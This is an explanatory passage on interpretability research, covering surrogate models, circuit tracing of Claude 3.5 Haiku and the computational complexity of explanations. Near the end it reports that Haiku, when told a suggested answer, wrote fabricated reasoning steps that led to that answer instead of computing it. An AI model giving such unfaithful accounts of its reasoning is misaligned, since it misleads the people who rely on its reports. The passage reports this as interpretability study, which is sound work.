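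Retraining a model raises a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that if variables are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and place every pair in order. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a model that uses only x₁ predicts as well as one that uses only x₂. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it changes with the model. Declaring a tie would keep the ranking stable but hide which variable each model uses. This is another consequence of the Rashomon effect, and an explanation of one model may therefore not apply to its replacement.

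### A good match on familiar data

A surrogate may also be faithful only on the kind of data used to build it. If (1, 1) never occurs in that data, the constant 0 imitates the product perfectly, and x₁ + x₂ imitates exclusive-or perfectly. At (1, 1), however, the constant gives 0 when the product is 1, and the sum gives 2 when exclusive-or is 0. A high fidelity score on the original data would not reveal these errors.

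Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found similar failures in transformers. They simplified the models' attention layers, rather than fitting surrogates to inputs and outputs, and compared the simplified models with the originals. This tests the same assumption, that a simpler model which matches the original on familiar inputs will also match it on new ones.

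Researchers trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the models could predict the right closing bracket. When they reduced the queries and keys in one attention layer to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified model kept broad information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the original needed for unfamiliar cases.

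Another simplification restricted the attention layer to the token with the highest score. This worked well on new arrangements, but on more deeply nested brackets the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. A surrogate can therefore lead people to overestimate a model's ability as well as underestimate it.

Friedman and colleagues also tested models trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and looked only at characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models usually matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. When the simplified head was one that seemed to help copy words from earlier in the code, the predictions matched on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the new languages.

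One reason may be that simplification keeps what varies most, even when something else matters more. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy and one hard property of its inputs. Keeping only the two dimensions of its representation with the most variation preserved the easy property perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. The hard property began to reappear only when at least four dimensions were kept.

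### Useful simplification or wrong explanation

Rudin objects to surrogates in principle, arguing that a surrogate for a model people still need must be wrong about it somewhere. If the surrogate agreed with the original everywhere, people could use the surrogate instead. Ribeiro and colleagues accept part of this, saying that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. People can also deliberately build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

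Páez replies that scientists learn from models they know to be false, such as the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and never collide. Will Fleisher and Emily Sullivan also compare surrogates with idealised models in science and ask when an idealisation becomes a deception.

Páez explains that the comparison is imperfect. Physicists sometimes simplify a problem because they cannot yet solve the full version, and hope to restore the details later. Restoring all the details to a surrogate would turn it into the opaque model it was meant to explain. Other idealisations leave out whatever makes no difference and keep the true causes. Surrogates are not guaranteed to do this, because equally accurate surrogates may use different variables.

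Páez therefore judges a surrogate by whether people can use it to work out how the original model's output would change if its inputs were different. On this view, researchers should test whether people can do this, but such tests are uncommon. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating explanations of this "what if" kind included user studies.

The linear surrogate for the product partly supports both sides. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the product is at least 0.5. An applicant at (0, 0) can use the surrogate to see that changing one variable will not be enough (0.25) but changing both will (0.75). The surrogate gives the right decision for every possible change, although all its numbers are wrong. But if the interest rate depends on the exact score, the same surrogate is misleading. It predicts that changing one variable will improve this applicant's score by 0.5, when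 the real improvement is zero. The true effect of changing one variable is always either 0 or 1.

Whether the surrogate is a harmless simplification therefore depends on the question. It becomes deceptive if someone uses it to answer the question about interest rates without mentioning the error. An overall fidelity score would not be a sufficient warning, because the applicant needs to know how reliable the surrogate is for the change they are considering. For exclusive-or, the linear surrogate fails on either view, because it suggests that neither variable matters when changing either one always reverses the output.

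Rudin's position is stronger when a better simple model is available. The tree for the product is exact and has only three end points, so there is no good reason to accept the linear surrogate's errors. A large random forest may have no exact tree that a person could read. Rudin would then look for an interpretable model to replace the forest, but a patient or an auditor may have to deal with the forest a hospital already uses.

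A surrogate that matches the original model on every existing record can still mislead people who use it to decide what to change. Suppose two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every record. A surrogate that outputs x₂ then perfectly imitates a model that outputs x₁ on those records, but changing only x₂ has no effect on the model's output. The two agree on only two of the four possible inputs. To meet Páez's standard, researchers therefore have to compare a surrogate with the original on inputs that people might bring about, including combinations that do not appear in the records. TREPAN runs the network on newly generated inputs, which can help if those inputs include the changes that people want to make.

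## Tracing a language model's answer through a substitute network

A surrogate that imitates only a model's outputs can reach the same answers in a different way. Researchers at Anthropic tried to reduce this risk by building a substitute that also copies what each layer of neurons does. They published two papers on this method, called circuit tracing, in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

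### Replacing the neurons

The researchers built the substitute from transcoders. A transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given. Transcoders are trained much like sparse autoencoders, with the same kind of sparsity penalty. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines the error to be minimised as the squared distance between the layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

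*Sparse Transformer* compares the two methods on a test model in which each active neuron adds a known direction to the output. The transcoder's directions had about 53% higher average cosine similarity to the true directions than the autoencoder's did.

In an ordinary transcoder, each feature contributes to the output of a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

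ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. This is useful because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

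The largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. Training one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours, or 160 days, on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The researchers built the replacement model by swapping all the neurons for these features and leaving the attention layers unchanged. For the small model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on all text would probably be higher. Errors build up because each layer receives input that earlier layers have distorted.

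Other replacement models seem to do better on narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion weights, but on prompts written for its own tasks. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 neuron layers of an image generator, which then produced recognisably the same, though not identical, pictures.

### Matching the original on one prompt

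A replacement model that gives a different answer can't be used to explain the original's answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original and record the difference between each layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction of it. They add these differences to the replacement model as fixed error terms. They also fix the attention shares, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, at their values from the original run. The result, which they call a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

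The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the substitute is good. Suppose a layer computes x² and the transcoder predicts 4x. When x is 3, the real output is 9 and the prediction is 12, so the error term is −3 and the corrected output is exactly 9. If x then changes to 4 and the error term stays at −3, the real output and the prediction are both 16, but the corrected output is 13.

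The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the local replacement model reaches its answer. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The number on the edge between two features is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to the later one. Since the attention shares are fixed, the edges leading into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a feature that makes the model output "Austin" might receive 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals, 1 from features for Dallas and 0.5 from error terms. Its total input would be 6.5, nearly half of it from the Texas features.

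Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers use software to remove the nodes and edges that least influence the answer. The pruned graph typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained. People then group features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method the researchers tried could make all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automating part of this work.

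### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku assigns a 98% probability to "Austin" as the continuation of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It might first identify the state and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues checked the attribution graph for the intermediate step of identifying the state.

They found several features for the idea of a capital. Some were most active on the English word, while others also responded to it in other languages. They put the features for different Texas topics, such as the state's law and government, into another group. A third group raised the probability of capitals in general, and a fourth raised the probability of "Austin". One feature in the "say Austin" group was active on text about landmarks in central Texas. The main paths between the groups were as follows:

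1. The Dallas features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas features.
2. The capital features activate the "say a capital" features.
3. The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.
4. The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, without going through Texas.

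So the graph contains both the two-step reasoning and a shortcut. To check the graph, the researchers changed the features' activations in Haiku itself. When they set the Dallas features to minus twice their normal activation, the Texas features became much less active, but the "say a capital" features barely changed. Haiku then favoured other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku no longer gave a capital.

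They also replaced Texas with other places. To find features for California, for example, they used the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* were:

| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
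|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that Haiku can use a representation of the state to find the capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento" from a prompt that mentions only Dallas. But the researchers had to push the features well beyond their normal activations, especially for places that are not US states. The swaps also do not show how much the original answer depended on Texas and how much on the shortcut.

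The method can also reveal unexpected mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

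### How much the graphs leave out

Nobody can interpret the error terms or trace where they come from, so the researchers measure how much of each graph depends on them. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens. For one example prompt, these scores were 0.80 and 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer started in error terms.

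The replacement score is lower because the gaps compound along a path. If features or tokens supply 80% of the input at every step, people can trace 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence through two steps and 51% through three. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports average scores of 0.90 and 0.62 over 100 prompts for a newer kind of cross-layer transcoder. The replacement score of 0.62 means that error terms still accounted for about 38% of the influence.

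On unusual prompts, error terms can dominate the trace. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the whole in one to two hours, though checking it takes longer. That compares well with the day per circuit that Gao and colleagues needed for their sparse models. Each graph explains only one token of an answer, and the researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

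The graphs also show only active features, which makes it hard to explain why a model did not do something. For example, features for being unable to answer a question are active in Haiku by default. Features for familiar names suppress them, and Haiku may then make up an answer if it lacks the facts. To find this circuit, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

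### Why the method takes attention as given

An attention layer calculates its shares by multiplying queries by keys, so the effect of a feature at one token depends on the features at another. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs. Fixing the shares avoids this problem and lets researchers add up the edges. The graph can then show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved.

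This sometimes leaves out the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention but omits the reason the model attended to it, which is that the word before it was also "Aunt". Researchers already understood this mechanism from studies of much smaller models.

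Another prompt gave three options for the year the Second World War ended, and Haiku correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how Haiku had recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers then found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but they could only guess how these directed attention. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for building such graphs, cites later work on tracing attention through interactions between features.

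### Whether the substitute uses the same mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how far a substitute uses the same mechanisms as the original. They test it by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. The transcoder for x² would fail this test, because it gives 13 instead of 16 when x changes from 3 to 4.

The researchers first removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. They then compared how broader changes affected the small model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects had similar directions in both (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers, and the sizes of the effects became badly wrong. A graph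 is therefore more reliable for a short step than for a long chain of steps.

The interventions on single prompts are also weaker evidence than they may seem. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. Only the effects on later steps and the final answer really test the explanation. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where this had the largest effect.

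Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 shows how an explanation can be roughly right but wrong in detail. The graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

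Training may reward cross-layer transcoders for leaving out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical model with a known mechanism, the transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results.

Suppose one layer of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and the next turns "Texas" into "southern state". A faithful substitute needs two active features, one for each step. But a cross-layer transcoder can use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer and "southern state" to the second. Merging the two steps lowers the sparsity penalty, as it did for the "blue square" feature. Under the formula that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty falls by 29% to 50% if both outputs are equally strong. The substitute matches the original exactly whenever the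 prompt mentions Dallas. But if someone activates "Texas" by hand, the original produces "southern state" and the substitute does not.

This objection barely weakens the explanation of the Dallas prompt, because the graph contained the Texas step and the swaps confirmed it in Haiku. It matters more when a graph shows a direct path and someone concludes that the model memorised the answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their Copenhagen example. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. The shorter cross-layer graph does not show these steps, so it would be unfaithful if they also occur in the original model.

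Another possibility is to use the model's original neurons instead of transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. In its tests, replacing a model's layers with transcoders changed the model's predictions more than replacing them with simplified versions of the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons, but they had simplified the neurons by setting weak activations to zero.

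Researchers could also train transcoders to be more faithful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder if small changes in the input affect its output and the original's differently. At x = 3, for example, x² rises at a rate of 6 and 4x at a rate of 4, so training would penalise the difference even if an error term made the outputs equal. Anthropic explores this idea in a Transformer Circuits Thread note that it calls very preliminary.

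Other groups can now make these checks. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for producing the graphs for models with public weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text. Lindsey and colleagues regard the method as an interim step and expect to publish significantly different methods.

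Researchers can test some explanations without changing anything inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that someone had already worked out the answer and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which leads to 4. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. If so, a different suggestion should lead to a different cosine. The researchers tried 1, 2 and 3, and each time Haiku wrote steps that led to the suggested answer. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could calculate, it gave the correct answer whatever they suggested.

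This is stronger evidence than the match on a single prompt, because the explanation correctly predicted what the original model would do on new prompts. But the researchers chose the question with a clear idea of what they might find. The graph also could not show why Haiku used the suggestion, since that depends on attention.

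## How hard it is to compute an explanation

Circuit tracing takes a lot of computation, and pruning a model doesn't guarantee finding the smallest circuit. Better algorithms might solve both problems, unless no fast algorithm exists. Computer scientists have proved how the computation needed to find an explanation grows with the size of the model. Their results bear on Greif's premise that people can make a model's complexity manageable, because a short explanation may exist but take too long to find, even for a computer.

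Much of this work concerns finding the smallest set of inputs that determines a model's answer. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call a set of inputs a sufficient reason if holding their values fixed keeps the answer the same, whatever values the other inputs take. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that their income and existing debt were enough for a rejection, regardless of everything else on the form.

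### An example with three inputs

Suppose a model has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, that can each be 0 or 1, and it outputs yes if (x₁ and x₂) or x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), x₃ alone is a sufficient reason, so the smallest sufficient reason has one input. The pair x₁ and x₂ is also sufficient, but x₁ alone is not, because the output at (1, 0, 0) is no.

One shortcut is to start with all three inputs and drop them one at a time, as long as the rest still determine the answer. Dropping x₁ and then x₂ leaves only x₃. But dropping x₃ first means keeping both x₁ and x₂, so the search misses the smaller set. The set it finds is subset-minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would be enough, although a different set may have fewer inputs.

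Checking every set would avoid this problem, but a model with 30 inputs has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, sets. Testing even one set can be slow, because a set that fixes ten inputs leaves about a million combinations of the other 20. Across all the sets, there are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, combinations to test. At a million a second, this would take six and a half years. With 60 inputs, it would take more than a quadrillion years.

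### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Anyone can check a selection by adding it up, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly when the numbers are long. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, and the results below depend on this or similar assumptions.

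For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is quick to check. For instance, a single counterexample shows that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason.

Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy are probably harder, because even checking a suggested solution may require a long search. If someone suggests that ten of a neural network's 30 inputs are enough to determine its answer, they still have to show that none of the million combinations of the other 20 changes it. Solving a counting problem means finding how many solutions there are, and computer scientists believe that the hardest counting problems, called #P-complete, are harder still.

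### No model is simplest for every question

Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams, linear models and basic multilayer neural networks, all with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that separate branches can rejoin. The linear models output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold.

The researchers considered two other queries besides the smallest sufficient reason. The first is to find the smallest number of inputs that have to change to reverse the answer. In the example at (1, 1, 1), that number is two, because x₃ and either x₁ or x₂ have to change. The second is to fix some inputs and count how many combinations of the rest give a yes. If x₁ is fixed at 1, three of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃ do.

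| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the answer | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Complete for the second level |
| Number of combinations that give a yes | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model because the inputs can be sorted by importance. Suppose a model outputs yes if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 6, and all four inputs are 1. Fixing x₁ guarantees a sum of only 5, but fixing x₂ as well guarantees 8. No other single input guarantees as much as x₁, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs. Finding it took two checks, although the four inputs have 16 subsets.

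A tree has no such order. A tree for the three-input example might test x₃ first, then x₁ if x₃ is 0, and then x₂ if x₁ is 1. Two of its leaves output no. An explanation of (1, 1, 1) must fix x₃ or x₁ to rule out the leaf where x₃ and x₁ are both 0, and x₃ or x₂ to rule out the other. Fixing x₃ alone rules out both. A large tree may have thousands of such leaves, each with its own list of inputs that would rule it out if fixed. Finding the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one from every list is an NP-complete problem called minimum hitting set.

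Counting is easy for trees, because every input ends at exactly one leaf. In the example, the leaf for x₃ = 1 covers four of the eight possible inputs and the other yes leaf covers one, so the model outputs yes for five. For a linear model, many combinations of weights can reach the threshold, and counting them exactly is hard if the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can count them by tallying how many combinations give each possible sum.

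Linear models are easier than trees for one query and harder for another. Networks are never easier than either, but for counting, linear models are in the same complexity class as networks. An efficient algorithm can still approximate the count for linear models to within any chosen percentage, while under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can do this for networks.

These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale and limited the number of digits in the weights. They proved that the smallest change is then easier to find for networks with six layers than for networks with 36, though this result also depends on an unproven assumption.

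### Votes among several models

Many practical systems are ensembles, such as random forests, which combine the votes of several models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared them with single models. Some of the results in this table come from earlier work:

| Query | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
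| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Complete for the second level | Polynomial | Complete for the second level |
| Exact SHAP values | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Finding the smallest change can be hard even with only two linear models. Suppose each input determines whether one number from a list is included in a sum. One model outputs yes if the sum is at least 1,000, and the other outputs yes if it is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the sum is exactly 1,000, so finding a change that gets a yes from both means solving the NP-complete problem described above. Someone could read either model in a minute and still be unable to tell whether both can ever output yes together.

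For trees, by contrast, all the queries in the table except the smallest sufficient reason take only polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. The algorithms need on the order of mᵏ steps for k trees with at most m leaves each, which is about 33,000 steps for three trees with 32 leaves but about 10¹⁵⁰ for 100 such trees. Limiting the size of the trees instead doesn't help, since the queries stay hard for many trees of a fixed small size. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones if explanations matter, though a person may still find the deep trees harder to read.

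### Finding the source of the difficulty

The distinction between the size of the trees and their number comes from parameterised complexity, which studies how the number of steps an algorithm takes depends on particular quantities. If a problem has size n and another quantity k, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps is practical as long as k is small. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, it takes about a million steps, whereas an algorithm that takes nᵏ steps would take 10³⁰.

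In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) apply this to trees, rule lists and their ensembles. For a single tree, a computer can find a subset-minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time, and only the smallest one is hard to find. For a long rule list, a subset-minimal reason is also hard to find, even when each rule has only a few conditions. The smallest sufficient reason remains hard to find even if its size is limited to a constant. Explanations are easier to find when the list has few rules. The list for predicting reoffending has only three, so a computer can easily explain its predictions in this sense.

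We can therefore use the proofs to decide what to simplify. Someone with a long rule list should try to use fewer rules, since shortening each rule will not remove the worst cases.

### The cost of exact SHAP values

With 30 variables, the formula for a single SHAP value has 2²⁹ terms, or about 537 million. Some models have shortcuts. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies them for models that add up a separate function of each input.

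An additive model applies a function to each input and sums the results. If the output is the sum itself and the inputs are independent, an input's SHAP value is its function's value minus that function's average, regardless of the other inputs. If the model turns the sum into a yes or no, the SHAP value depends on how often the other inputs bring the sum close enough to the threshold for this input to change the answer, which requires counting combinations of those inputs. Exact SHAP values can therefore be easy to compute for an additive credit score, but computing them for the decision to approve a loan is #P-complete.

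The difficulty also depends on the kind of input. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all in each function, but it can't do this for inputs such as exact income. For those inputs, the values for the sum are still easy to compute if the functions are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces, but computing them is #P-complete if the functions are neural networks or ensembles of trees. Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty does not depend on the kind of input in this way for ordinary trees or neural networks.

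Additive models also make it possible to prove that a sufficient reason is the smallest one. For an ordinary neural network, this can take an exponential number of checks with a verifier, a program that proves whether a network meets a stated requirement on every input in a range. Each check is NP-hard in the worst case. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to the one for linear models. The method computes how far each input's small network can push the sum toward the opposite answer when that input changes within a given range. It then sorts the inputs by this amount and finds how many of the most important ones have to be fixed. With 1,000 inputs, this last step takes about ten checks, because each check rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

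People usually interpret these models by plotting each input's function at sampled points, which the researchers show can mislead. In a model trained on credit data, one input's function fell far enough between the sampled points to reverse a positive answer. The plots missed this drop, so they suggested that a different input was the only one that could lower the sum, and that fixing it would guarantee a positive answer.

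### Explanations for realistic inputs

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other inputs, including unrealistic ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies small images as 0 or 1. A set of pixels might determine the answer for every real image of a digit but fail if the remaining pixels show part of a cat. Adding pixels to rule out such cases would lengthen the explanation without adding information about digits.

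Considering only realistic combinations of inputs can make explanations shorter. In the three-input example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in practice, x₁ alone becomes a sufficient reason at (1, 1, 1). But somebody has to decide which inputs are realistic, and for images this usually takes another model, often a neural network. Amir and colleagues proved that explaining the original model together with this detector of unrealistic inputs is at least as hard as explaining the detector. For the tree that classifies digits, finding even a subset-minimal sufficient reason goes from polynomial to NP-hard. A simple model can therefore lose its computational advantage if people want explanations that apply only to realistic cases.

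### Circuits with guarantees

The search for circuits inside a network raises the same question, with the network's components in place of its inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. In their example, a model has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components calculate x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. The repeated components cancel in pairs, so the model outputs x₂.

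| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Components in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | 1 |

Ablating single components can be misleading, as the locally minimal circuit shows. Components 2 and 3 both calculate x₁ and cancel each other out. Removing either one changes the output, so both look necessary, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

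Hadad and colleagues credit Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), who analysed the complexity of circuit discovery, with the idea of a quasi-minimal circuit and a fast way to find one. The method orders the components and repeatedly halves the range that must contain the point where the circuit stops working. With 1,000 components, this takes about ten checks. But the resulting circuit may contain hundreds of unnecessary components, since only one of its components has to be necessary. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components, or about a million for 1,000 components. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every possible one takes a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of components.

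The amount of computation also depends on how a circuit is checked. Researchers usually compare it with the full model on a sample of inputs, which is fast. Hadad and colleagues instead ran the circuit and the model side by side in a verifier, which proved that their outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other for every small change to the given images. They tested this on image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The circuits' components were single neurons for MNIST and, for the others, filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

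| Images | Average size of sampled circuits | Share that held for all small changes | Average size of proven circuits | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Finding a circuit from samples took less than a second on average, but most of these circuits failed for some small change to the images. In these tests, the proven circuits took much longer to find but were only slightly larger, so they were almost as easy to read. The researchers also tested circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average, as in the pruning experiments on language models. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits still matched the model when the other components could take any values that arise from small changes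 to the images.

The guarantee covers only a small region around each image, so a circuit might fail on a very different image. The models were small networks of the kind used in an annual verification competition. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, and they did not test language models.

### Worst cases and trained models

All these proofs concern worst cases. If a problem is NP-complete for neural networks, then (assuming P and NP differ) no polynomial-time algorithm solves it for every network, but it may still be easy for many networks. Barceló and colleagues proved some of their results by building networks that simulate arbitrary logical formulas. Training on photographs or text may never produce networks like these. The researchers suggest looking for the quantities that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

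Programs often solve NP-complete problems, including minimum hitting set, quickly in practice. Hadad and colleagues used such a program to find a lower limit on the size of any circuit that works. In some runs, a simple method that removes components one at a time produced a circuit of exactly this size, which must therefore be the smallest possible, even though finding the smallest circuit is hard in the worst case.

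A sufficient reason must hold for every combination, and without such a proof, a heuristic can easily miss exceptions. If one combination in a million reverses a model's answer, someone who tests 10,000 random combinations will miss it about 99% of the time. Random tests are better at estimating how often an explanation holds. With the same 10,000 tests, the estimate would usually be within about one percentage point of the true share, which may be enough for many purposes.

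*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines which parts of the input to a handwritten-digit classifier could be removed without ever changing a prediction. The input has 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks determined every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, 15 were needed. For example, two inputs that differed only in one of the four extra blocks got different predictions. Simas could establish this without trying every input because the classifier was a decision tree, so comparing its leaves was enough. For models in the form of compact logical circuits, even checking whether a single input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

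Most of the 4.3 billion inputs probably look nothing like digits, so 11 blocks may be the more useful answer for someone who will only classify handwriting. If strangers can submit any input, 15 is safer. Anyone reporting either number has to say which inputs it covers.

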